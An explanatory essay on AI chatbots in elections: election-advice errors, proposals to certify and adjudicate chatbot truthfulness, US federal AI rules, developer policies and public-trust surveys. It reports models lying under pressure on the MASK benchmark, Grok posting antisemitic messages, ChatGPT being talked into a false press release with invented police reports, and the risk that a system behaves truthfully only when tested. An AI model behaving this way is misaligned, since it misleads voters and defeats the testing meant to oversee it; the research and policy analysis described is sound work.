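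Days before the Welsh election of 7 May 2026, BBC Wales journalists posed as fictional voters and questioned chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CARE reports that several gave inaccurate and confusing answers. Some named the wrong constituency or listed candidates who weren't on the ballot, according to the campaign consultant Will Robinson's newsletter, *A Scottish Post*.

The think tank Demos found similar problems when it tested five AI services before the Scottish election held on the same day. It found factual errors in 34.1% of the responses, including the wrong election date, wrong information about whether voters needed identification, and an expenses scandal that never happened (Local Government Lawyer, *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*). A response with one small error counts the same as one with an invented scandal, so the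 percentage alone is a poor measure of harm.

Chatbots can also give skewed voting recommendations. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested popular chatbots and warned people not to use them for voting advice. Erikson reports that the chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and largely ignored the middle ground. In a second test, before the municipal elections of March 2026, the chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because there is less text about local parties to learn from.

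Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 10% of Dutch voters ask a chatbot, it recommends the wrong party to a fifth of them, and a quarter of those follow its advice. Then 0.5% of the vote would go to the wrong party. The Dutch lower house allocates its 150 seats almost in proportion to votes, so each seat takes about 0.67%. Random errors would mostly cancel out, as with personal delegates' mistakes, but errors that all favoured the same two parties could give them votes worth about three-quarters of a seat between them.

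Campaigns are also learning to influence these answers. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* that candidates need to appear on sites that chatbots learn from, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. This can help voters. Chatbots had so little information about one transit board election near Denver that a candidate got profiles on the reference site Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents. But a voter who uses a chatbot to avoid campaign material may still be reading some of it, unlabeled.

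### Whether more information is worth the errors

Erikson defends keeping chatbot advice on the grounds that the alternatives mostly serve people who already know a lot. The usual Dutch tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask people to respond to a set of statements and compare their answers with the parties' positions. Similar tools elsewhere attract users who are more educated and more interested in politics. A chatbot will explain what a statement means, at any hour and without making anyone feel stupid. There is also some evidence that people learn from chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

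The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) is more concerned with tone. A chatbot can misstate a party's position and present the mistake as objective truth. Many people look for advice only in the last few days before an election, when they have little time to find out that it was wrong. Voters expect a party's leaflet to be one-sided, but they have no similar reason to suspect a confident answer from a program that has helped them with other tasks, such as a tax return.

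In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. The ban seems too broad if it also stops them from reasonably explaining how the parties differ. The Dutch results are a good reason not to let a chatbot recommend a party, because the recommendation depends on many judgements that voters can't see. They are a much weaker reason to stop it from setting out what each party says about sewage fines, with links to the manifestos, because voters can check those and draw their own conclusions.

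Chatbots should send people to the electoral authority for practical questions about voting. Dates, polling stations and identification rules have official answers that are easy to look up, so a chatbot adds little by answering from memory and can do serious damage if it is wrong. Someone who has learned a great deal from a chatbot about the parties' policies may still be unable to vote if it also told her, wrongly, that she didn't need identification.

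## Who would judge and enforce honesty in political machines

An electoral authority knows the polling date, so it can settle whether a chatbot got it wrong, but a claim about what a bill will cost is much harder to settle. Suppose an opposition party's chatbot tells voters, "The water bill will add £200 a year to what you pay." The government's estimate is £40. The party's figure comes from a study, funded by water companies, that assumes the companies will keep polluting, pay heavy fines every year and pass the whole cost on to customers. If a rule forbids negligent falsehoods, somebody has to decide whether this is one and what should happen to whoever is responsible.

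Evans and colleagues propose a certifier, which would test an AI system before the public uses it, and an adjudicator, which would examine disputed statements afterwards. Either could be a government agency, an industry body or a decentralised project like Wikipedia.

### Certifying the party's chatbot

The certifier probably couldn't check the £200 claim itself, because the bill might not exist yet during testing. But it could check how the chatbot handles such claims, for example by giving it two conflicting estimates of a policy's cost and seeing whether it reports both or presents the more convenient one as settled.

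Evans and colleagues want to know how often a system states negligent falsehoods and how bad its worst ones are. Measuring the rate takes many questions. If a chatbot states one negligent falsehood in every 1,000 answers, a certifier that asks 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of seeing none. It would need about 3,000 answers without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Software would have to ask most of these questions, and a system might be truthful when software questions it but not when people do.

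An average can also make a serious lie look minor. Suppose the certifier scores every claim from 0 to 1 for accuracy. One chatbot makes ten slightly exaggerated claims, scoring 0.8 each. Another makes nine perfect claims and one that is completely false. The exaggerator falls short of a perfect score by a total of 2 points and the liar by only 1, so the liar looks better. Evans and colleagues suggest raising each shortfall to a power, so that severe falsehoods count for more. If the certifier cubes the shortfalls, the exaggerator's total is 0.08 and the liar's is still 1. Whoever chooses the power also decides how much exaggeration a party can get away with.

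Testers would look for the worst cases by trying to provoke falsehoods. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system like today's could avoid every falsehood. They suggest a more modest requirement, that a system should never lie to defend an earlier mistake. If a tester shows the chatbot the government's £40 estimate, it should admit that the £200 figure is disputed and not make up reasons to dismiss the estimate.

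A certificate is worth little if the party can change the chatbot the next day. A new instruction to "always use the £200 figure" could invalidate weeks of testing. The certifier therefore needs a way to confirm that voters are using the system it tested. This would be awkward in a campaign, when parties change their messages daily.

### Adjudicating the £200 claim

Suppose a voter reports the claim to the adjudicator. The adjudicator needs a record of the whole conversation, since "what you pay" could mean this voter's bill or the average one. After hearing evidence, including the party's, it finds the study weak because companies facing heavy fines would probably fix some of their storm tanks, and concludes that the cost is likely to be between £30 and £70. If similar AI systems given the same documents mostly report that the estimates disagree, the claim is a negligent falsehood because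 the chatbot confidently said "will". The chatbot could have avoided this by telling voters that a study paid for by water companies estimates the cost at £200 and the government estimates it at £40.

A careful ruling might take weeks, and slowness was one of the faults a federal court found in Ohio's law on false campaign statements. Evans and colleagues suggest several tiers of inquiry. Cheap software would predict what a full inquiry would conclude, and the adjudicator would hold one only if the prediction was very uncertain or someone was willing to pay for it. This would work well for statements that give the wrong polling date, but predictions would be uncertain for disputed forecasts about a bill, so those would still take weeks.

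Evans and colleagues also want many rulings to be provisional. If water bills rise by £190 two years later because of the Act, the adjudicator should reverse its decision and refund any fine, though this would not restore the votes the party lost.

The two institutions partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A certifier can stop a bad system before it does harm, while an adjudicator deals with real conversations that no tester thought of. Independent groups could help both by questioning chatbots already in use and publishing what they find, as Demos and BBC Wales did before the May 2026 elections.

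### Who bears responsibility

Responsibility depends on how the £200 figure got into the conversation. If the party gave the chatbot accurate documents and the chatbot misread them, the developer is mainly responsible. The party is responsible if it told the chatbot to use a figure it had no good reason to trust, or withheld the government's estimate. If the figure came from a misprint in a trusted official document, Evans and colleagues think nobody should face a penalty. But an AI system that supplied the false figure could itself have stated a negligent falsehood.

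To assign responsibility, the adjudicator would need to see the party's instructions to the chatbot. Parties would want to keep these secret, so the adjudicator might have to read them in confidence.

An informal test shows how easily a user can get a chatbot to write a false statement by lying to it. In November 2024, Pierre Lemieux, writing for Econlib, asked several chatbots to draft a presidential press release claiming that Haitian immigrants were stealing and eating Americans' pets, and told them the claim was untrue. Gemini, Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT refused, but Grok wrote the release with repeated warnings against using it. One of Lemieux's readers then told ChatGPT that police had reports of three such incidents, and the chatbot wrote a release.

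These models are now very old, but no model can verify that a police report it hasn't seen is fake. Under the rule Evans and colleagues propose, the person who gave ChatGPT the invented reports would be responsible. If a party's staff did this, the party could not blame the developer.

### How the judges could go wrong

A government that controlled the adjudicator could influence what machines tell millions of people. Evans and colleagues describe how this might happen. In a political dispute, ministers might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings then become precedents. If the adjudicator relies on AI systems it had approved as truthful, the bias could persist long after those judges have left. Ministers could do this without banning any opinion, as long as the judges treated the government's cost estimates as the truth. The government's estimate is better than the opposition's in the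 water example, but it may be worse in the next dispute.

Judges can also enforce an honest mistake as accepted truth. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne, and later accepted that it spreads through the air. A machine that confidently told legislators that April to pay for better ventilation because the virus was airborne would have been right, but an adjudicator that deferred to the WHO might have penalised it.

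A more basic problem is that nobody can compare a statement directly with the truth. Judges decide what is credible based on the evidence, so a standard of truthfulness can only enforce credibility. A developer who trains a model to pass the judges' tests is training it to say what the judges will believe. That is usually true, but it can be false when the truth is surprising or when almost everybody wants to believe a falsehood.

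Suppose everyone in a town, including the judges, wrongly believes that its new flood wall is high enough. A machine may be penalised for telling the council that the wall is too low. But if it agrees with the town, it will also have to give wrong answers about insurance and new housing, or contradict itself.

People might also trust a certified chatbot too much. Even if it can't state falsehoods, its owner can still use misleading truths, emotional stories and insinuation, and voters who have seen the certificate may be less careful. In the British persuasion experiments, telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so a manipulative party might lose very little influence by giving up lies.

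These are good reasons to keep the claims in a certificate modest. "This chatbot rarely states obvious falsehoods" would be safer than "This chatbot is truthful". But a standard is still worth having, just as perjury laws are worth having even though courts have to rely on what judges and juries find credible.

### Limiting the judges' power

One remedy is to penalise only egregious falsehoods. Evans and colleagues think a standard should mainly target claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth, with penalties that rise sharply with severity. The £200 claim might escape penalty under this rule because a study supports it, but a claim that the bill would cost every household £5,000 a year would be penalised. The rule would let through many damaging half-truths, but a captured adjudicator could do much less harm with it.

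Another remedy is to let machines express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, which would protect minority views. Evans and colleagues would even let a machine introduce a claim by saying that the adjudicator would probably consider it false. The machine that recommended ventilation in April 2020 could then have given its reasons and mentioned that the World Health Organization disagreed. They consider it a warning sign if machines are banned from expressing an opinion even with caveats.

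Having several evaluators makes it harder for one person to control them all but more likely that somebody controls at least one. Which effect matters more depends on how many evaluators must agree before anyone is punished. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured. If any one of them can impose a penalty, there is a 27% chance that a captured evaluator can do so. If two must agree, the chance that captured evaluators can impose a penalty on their own is under 3%.

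This calculation assumes that the captures are independent. If one minister appoints all three bodies, they could all be captured together, and having three would provide little protection. It would be better if different institutions appointed them. For example, the courts could appoint one and the parties in parliament could jointly appoint another. Requiring two bodies to agree would also make it harder to punish real falsehoods, but that seems acceptable in politics.

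### Truthfulness and even-handedness

A machine can be truthful without being even-handed. For example, it might accurately correct every false claim by the opposition but none by the government.

The two aims can also conflict, at least if even-handedness means giving both sides equal support. Suppose the government claims that sewage discharges fell by a third last year, the opposition claims that they rose, and reliable monitors on every storm tank show that the government is right. If a voter asks a chatbot who is right and it gives both claims equal weight, it treats the parties the same way but misleads her. The truthful answer is that the government is right, but opposition supporters may call the chatbot biased for saying so.

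The conflict mostly disappears if even-handedness means applying the same standards to both sides. The chatbot should support whichever party's claim matches the monitoring data, so it would have backed the opposition if discharges had risen. A regulator should therefore test a machine by swapping the parties in the question, keeping the evidence the same, and checking that the answer doesn't change, rather than by counting how often it agrees with each party and demanding equal numbers. If the voter asks whether the fall in discharges was worth the higher bills, monitoring data can't settle the question, and the chatbot should explain both sides' reasons.

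### The American order on federal AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that makes both ideas conditions for selling language models to the US government. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), calls them "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutral models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

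The order gives examples of three quite different past failures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in its images. This was inaccurate, so a rule on truthfulness would cover it. Another would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but would for people of other races, which was a failure of even-handedness. A third model's output stated that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would reject that view, but it is a value judgement, and neither principle fits it easily.

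A neutrality rule is not very neutral if it names only one side's ideology. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order also includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its description of DEI, which could bring its two principles into conflict. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to American employers, and applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more replies. If an official asks a model whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer should mention evidence like this. A supplier who wants to keep a contract might train the model to avoid the subject, even though reporting such evidence isn't manipulation.

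The guidance for federal agencies is milder. It comes from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees those agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask a supplier for its acceptable-use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test results; resources for users; and a way for users to report biased answers. They can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or the results of tests that use pairs of politically opposed questions. They can also ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government's regulations.

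Vought's guidance relies on paperwork to certify models. It requires agencies to obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, but it doesn't require an independent test. The order also lets suppliers meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's ideological judgements, for example by sharing its standing instructions. This makes the rule less oppressive than it sounds, because a supplier can disclose a model's leanings instead of guessing which ones the government would like.

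Government users report answers that they think break the principles, and the agency that bought the system decides whether they do. If the supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the system. The order creates no new right to challenge such a decision in court, though a supplier may have rights under ordinary contract law. The agencies decide what counts as ideological, and they answer to a president who has strong views on the subject, so the risk of capture is obvious.

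Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which tells its contracting officers how to apply the guidance, is dated 8 May. Contract terms reveal little about how officials will interpret "ideological dogmas", and the first decision to cancel a contract over a model's answers would reveal much more. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

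The order covers the executive branch. It doesn't apply to a senator who asks ChatGPT about Medicare, a House aide who drafts a bill with Claude, or a voter who uses either at home.

### What developers promise

For these users, the developers' own rules matter more. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published rules or instructions for their models, which they can change at any time.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies or misleading truths. This rule covers only sincere statements, so Claude may write a one-sided speech if a user asks for one. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic adds that this doesn't justify false balance where the evidence is clear, which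 is the right answer to the question about sewage monitors.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* also tells models not to mislead users, whether by stating falsehoods or by withholding important information, but in the February 2025 version explicit instructions could override this default. The same document tells models to be objective and not to steer users towards an agenda.

The two companies have differed more on campaigning. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic relaxed its rules in September 2025 and now mainly prohibits political uses that deceive people, disrupt elections or target voters. OpenAI's approach is easier to enforce, because an investigator only has to show that a customer was campaigning. Anthropic's approach lets a small charity use the model to make an honest case for a bill.

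xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That July, the instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the line.

Publishing instructions helps outsiders, who could see that line and criticise it, but nobody could have predicted from it exactly what Grok would post. Abiri similarly argues that the published principles in Anthropic's constitution help the public judge the system as a whole, but the reasons for a particular answer can remain obscure. A promise that a model won't lie therefore has to be checked by testing the model.

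### Testing for lies

Most tests of truthfulness count wrong answers, so they can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. In March 2025, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published a benchmark called MASK that tries to do this. It works roughly as follows:

1. The testers put a model under pressure to state something false. For example, they might tell it that it works for a party's press office and must defend the party's record, then ask whether discharges rose while the party was in government.
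2. In separate conversations without the pressure, they ask the model the same thing in several ways. If its answers agree, they treat them as its belief.
3. They compare the statement with the belief. If the two conflict, they count it as a lie.
4. They compare the belief with the facts to measure accuracy separately.

A model that consistently believes discharges fell, and says so even under pressure, is honest even if they rose. Many leading models of early 2025 lied in between a fifth and three-fifths of the cases. Larger models knew more facts but were no more honest.

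xAI has used MASK in deciding whether to release models. Its policy of August 2025 set a limit of one lie in every two cases. Grok 4 lied in 43% of them, and Grok 4.1, released that November, in 49% when it reasoned before answering. The questions are designed to provoke lies, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations, but the limit is still very lenient. All of these results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to newer models.

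The method also has limits. A model told to act as a press officer might treat the exercise as role-play. "Lie" would then be too harsh a word, though a voter reading the answer would be just as misled. A model that believes convenient falsehoods would also pass the test. A certifier could make the test more relevant by replacing the invented pressure with the instructions a party actually gives its chatbot.

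Other tests measure even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that gives models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposed political positions and checks whether the two replies are equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. These results call for some caution because Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model to grade the answers. A regulator needs both this test and MASK because a model can be even-handed and still lie. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test but lied in 43% of cases on MASK.

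### Laws already in force

By requiring disclosure, legislators have mostly avoided having to judge what is true. More than half of American states have laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, usually of a candidate. Some ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election, while others, such as Oregon, require campaigns to label them. These laws generally don't cover a chatbot's written claim that a bill will cost £200.

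Bans are also vulnerable in court. In 2024, California banned maliciously distributing deceptive AI-made election material, and a man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement sued. A federal judge struck down the ban in August 2025 for violating free speech. An older Californian law, in force since 2019, is more relevant to a party's chatbot. It prohibits using an online bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes, and disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply.

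Enforcement can depend on rules that have nothing to do with AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller number. A jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

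Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. The Act classes as high-risk AI systems meant to influence how people vote, except for tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for campaign logistics. The duties for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, include keeping automatic logs. These logs would give an adjudicator much of the record it needed.

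The EU's rules on political advertising have applied in full since October 2025. An advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor, and people must be able to find out what it cost and whether the sponsor targeted it. Sponsors may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. The rules forbid profiling people by sensitive data such as their religion or political opinions. They define political advertising so broadly that they may cover a party's chatbot. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU when the rules took effect, so some campaigning may move to chatbots and other channels that are harder to monitor.

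A chatbot could comply with all of these European rules by identifying itself and its party, and still tell voters that the water bill will cost them £200 a year. Even under South Australia's ban on inaccurate election advertisements, the party might defend the £200 as a forecast.

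## Public trust: what people say they would accept

A voter who hears from a party's chatbot that the water bill will cost her £200 a year usually can't check the figure, so she has to decide whether to trust it. Trust here is a willingness to rely on the chatbot without checking, and trustworthiness is what would make that willingness sensible. The chatbot is trustworthy if its figures are usually right and the party would suffer for giving her wrong ones.

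Legitimacy, the right to pass laws, is different from both. Parliament has that right even when its members deserve little trust about what a bill will cost. A machine would not gain it just by making excellent predictions.

People can trust a machine too much as well as too little. Suppose a tool summarises 100 bills for a legislator and gets 5 of them wrong. She will misunderstand 5 bills if she trusts every summary, and read 95 bills unnecessarily if she trusts none. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. For this legislator, that might mean checking the summaries where a mistake would do the most harm.

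Some voters may already trust chatbots too much. In a University of Strathclyde survey after the Scottish election of May 2026, 7% of respondents, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24, said they had used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for. Demos had found factual errors in roughly a third of chatbots' answers about that election. But people can use a chatbot without trusting it, and some may have checked its answers.

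Researchers also use the word "trust" loosely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. The average paper used the word more than 100 times, although only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust. Its meaning ranged from confidence that a system works to confidence in the institution that uses it.

### From 51% to 4%

In 2021, before ChatGPT came out, researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. This much-quoted figure is now mainly of historical interest. Support was above 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain, according to Lechterman. CNBC reported at the time that the survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries and asked about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. The question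 combined two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes.

A newer British figure seems to show the opposite. In September 2026, Edinburgh Napier University announced its findings on AI in parliamentary texts and added that only 4% of people would trust AI to make decisions in government. LBC's *Concern for accuracy* repeated the number without including the question people were asked.

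The 4% comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain between 3 and 28 June 2026. ONS (2026) asked which tasks, if any, they would trust AI to carry out, and let them choose as many as they liked. Someone who didn't choose "decision-making in government" hasn't explicitly rejected it, and may have just picked the first two or three tasks that appealed to them. Only 27% chose even the most popular task, customer service, and 32% wouldn't trust AI with any task.

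A direct question would therefore probably find more than 4% in favour. The ranking is better evidence. Government decisions came last, just behind caregiving at 5% and business decisions at 7%. Among people who would trust AI with at least one task, only about 6% chose government decisions.

Two other surveys asked about politics more directly. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) asked people in Britain and Japan how much they would support two uses of AI over the next few years, from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). YouGov's *Do you think it is acceptable or unacceptable for a government minister* (2025) asked about ministers who use chatbots.

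| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Giving some parliamentary seats to an AI | 51% of Europeans and 31% of Britons in favour |
| Pickering and colleagues, November 2024 | 990 people in Britain | "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | Average 2.12 out of 5 |
| Pickering and colleagues, November 2024 | The same 990 people | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Average 1.40 out of 5 |
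| YouGov, August 2025 | 5,708 British adults | A minister regularly using chatbots to help make decisions | 14% acceptable, 75% unacceptable |
| ONS, June 2026 | 3,510 people in Great Britain | Which tasks people would trust AI to carry out | 4% chose decision-making in government |

The YouGov percentages are correct only if the five published figures run in the usual order, from "completely acceptable" to "don't know". Pickering and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped a question or answered "don't know", a quarter of their British sample, so their averages describe only people with definite views.

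### Why the answers differ so much

Part of the difference comes from whether the AI would advise politicians or replace them. Nearly four in five British respondents gave replacement the lowest possible score, while almost half gave assistance that score. The distinction mattered less in Japan, where the average scores were 2.48 for assistance and 2.21 for replacement. British graduates were keener than non-graduates on AI that helps MPs, but less keen on AI that replaces MPs once the researchers allowed for general attitudes to AI.

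The average score for assistance was below the middle of the scale in both countries, and YouGov's result was at least as negative. The study's press release, Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, describes people in both countries as clear that support tools "are fine", but these results don't show that people are happy with machine advice.

Wording probably matters too. The phrase "better decisions" implies that the AI would help, while a minister who "regularly" uses a chatbot may sound lazy. "Robots" may suggest science fiction. In December 2025, 18% of British adults told YouGov that they trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, more than four times the ONS figure for decisions in government.

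None of these questions described a particular tool, and people can be much more favourable once they have examined one. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low survey warns* (2025) reports that the British charity Nesta had people discuss Magic Notes, a note-taking program for social workers, and that 74% afterwards thought its benefits outweighed its risks. But Magic Notes writes up meetings and doesn't recommend laws, so it is much easier to accept than a machine that advises ministers.

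Distrust of politicians does not seem to be the main explanation for the 2021 result. Pickering and colleagues did not find that the people who trust government least are the keenest on replacing politicians. In Britain, trust in government had no clear link with support for replacement, but people who trusted government more were keener on AI assistance. In Japan, people who trusted government more were keener on both. Biały and colleagues describe similar results from Taiwan and Thailand, where people seem to extend their trust in government to the machines it uses.

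Distrust may still affect the answers by changing what people compare AI with. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports a study of discrimination in public-sector hiring. People who first considered the limitations of human decision-making judged AI more favourably, while those who considered AI first became more critical of humans. Asking people about corrupt politicians just before asking about AI ones would probably increase support for AI in a survey on lawmaking too, although the study covered only hiring.

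People also seem to have become warier of AI since 2021. The share of people who told the ONS that AI brings more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found people less willing to accept decisions by AI in its second survey than in its first. The very small votes for AI candidates are weak evidence, but they fit these later results better than they fit the 51%.

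### Experiments that change the machine's role

Pickering and colleagues asked everyone both questions, so some people may have rated replacement lower because they had just seen a milder option. An experiment can avoid this by randomly giving each person only one arrangement to judge.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich surveyed 572 people in Germany in 2020. They described decisions made by European Union politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. To measure legitimacy, they asked whether citizens have a say, whether the process is fair and open, and whether the results are good. Politicians alone scored highest on giving citizens a say. Politicians with AI scored about as well as politicians alone on the process and the results. Biały and colleagues report that people consistently saw fully autonomous AI as illegitimate.

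This is good evidence that people care about who makes the final decision, but it measures only perceived legitimacy. If people couldn't tell the difference, they might rate a process in which lawmakers approve an AI's decisions without scrutiny as highly as one in which the AI only assists them.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies of how British people want the public sector to use AI. Participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, experts or citizens, and preferred it to act as an adviser. They accepted AI more readily when a decision was less ideological. Biały and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment with a similar result, in which people trusted a government chatbot less on parenting than on sorting rubbish.

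The same share of the weight can give a machine very different amounts of power. Suppose a machine has 25% of the weight and a minister has 75%, and they are setting the weekly hours of sewage discharge at which fines start. If she wants 12 and the machine recommends 8, the weighted average is 11. If they are deciding whether to have fines at all, she always wins. But if three ministers have 25% each and split two to one, the machine can create a tie by siding with the outvoted minister.

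NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* reports that 65% would be more comfortable if they could appeal to a human against an AI's decision, and 61% if they could find out how it makes decisions. Experiments suggest that information may reassure people less than they expect. Biały and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government projects. In a German study, more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again.

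### Getting losers to accept a decision

Laws work partly because people who opposed them usually obey them anyway. Political scientists call this "losers' consent" when the losers accept the decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could encourage it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through a website for paid research and asked them about three proposals, one of which was to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. The experiment worked like this:

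1. About half the participants gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI interviewer, which asked about their lives and their views on work.
2. Everyone voted on the proposals.
3. About half, including some who had given interviews and some who hadn't, saw a chart that placed the interviewed people according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support each proposal. They opened at least three people's profiles and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences.
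4. Everyone learned that the decision had gone against them, however they had voted.

The chart had a fairly large effect. Among people who hadn't given an interview, it raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it trusted the outcome more than roughly three-quarters of those who didn't. It also raised people's sense that they understood the decision by 0.77 standard deviations. Their views on the proposals hardly changed, so the chart seems to have made losing more acceptable without persuading them.

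The evidence is weaker for willingness to abide by the decision, which is closer to what losers' consent means. The chart raised this willingness by 0.34 standard deviations, but if it had no real effect, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing a difference at least this large.

The chart also raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The smaller effect is a concern for the design because a real system would need to interview the people it represents. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so people who agreed to an interview and came back a week later may already have differed from the rest.

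People who didn't see the chart got little more than the result, so almost any extra information might have helped. The experiment can't show whether AI did better than a human interviewer or a page of written reasons would have. Participants also lost nothing real when a proposal failed, unlike a worker counting on a higher minimum wage.

The most troubling part is that the outcome was fixed. The researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that the predicted support would match an outcome they had already picked. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but the chart increased trust in a process that didn't deserve it. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, then heard her own recorded voice and correctly concluded that the profiles were genuine, though this was no evidence for the result.

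A government could use the same kind of display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. Publishing the full vote and letting an independent body recount it would make this harder. Participants asked for similar safeguards in interviews afterwards, including vote tallies and credible outside oversight.

### Whether disclosure raises trust

Suvanto and colleagues argue that hidden use of AI in parliament could damage public trust when people discover it. They cite the Inter-Parliamentary Union's advice that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. Britain's government also advises its officials to be open about AI, but Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* points out that this guidance doesn't cover MPs.

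Disclosing AI use often lowers trust at first, though it may prevent a scandal later. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this drop in trust in 13 experiments, reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). People trusted someone less if she admitted using AI than if she didn't mention it, but they trusted her least if somebody else exposed her. The experiments covered work such as teaching and design, not lawmaking, but people also reacted badly to AI moderators and AI canvassers.

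This gives politicians a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Suppose an MP loses 5 points of trust if she admits that AI wrote her speech, and 15 if she hides it and is found out. She does better by hiding it if the chance of being found out is below one in three. Because AI detectors are unreliable, the chance may well be lower. Under a voluntary rule, it would then mostly be the members who follow it who lose out. A binding rule would be fairer, if somebody checks that members comply.

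Honest answers can also reduce trust. A chatbot that gives a range of £30 to £70 for the cost of a water bill may seem less impressive than one that confidently says £200. If parties choose chatbots by how much voters trust them, they may choose the confident one. So a regulator should not treat higher public trust as proof that a rule on honesty works.

A label that lowers trust can help people by making them doubt the figures in an MP's unchecked speech, but the same label may also make them doubt a reliable speech in which she checked every figure herself. "AI drafted this speech, and I checked its figures against official statistics" is much more useful than "AI-assisted", which could mean anything from corrected spelling to an invented argument. Researchers could compare the two labels by giving people ten speeches, five of them with false figures, and seeing which label better helps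 them trust only the five accurate ones.
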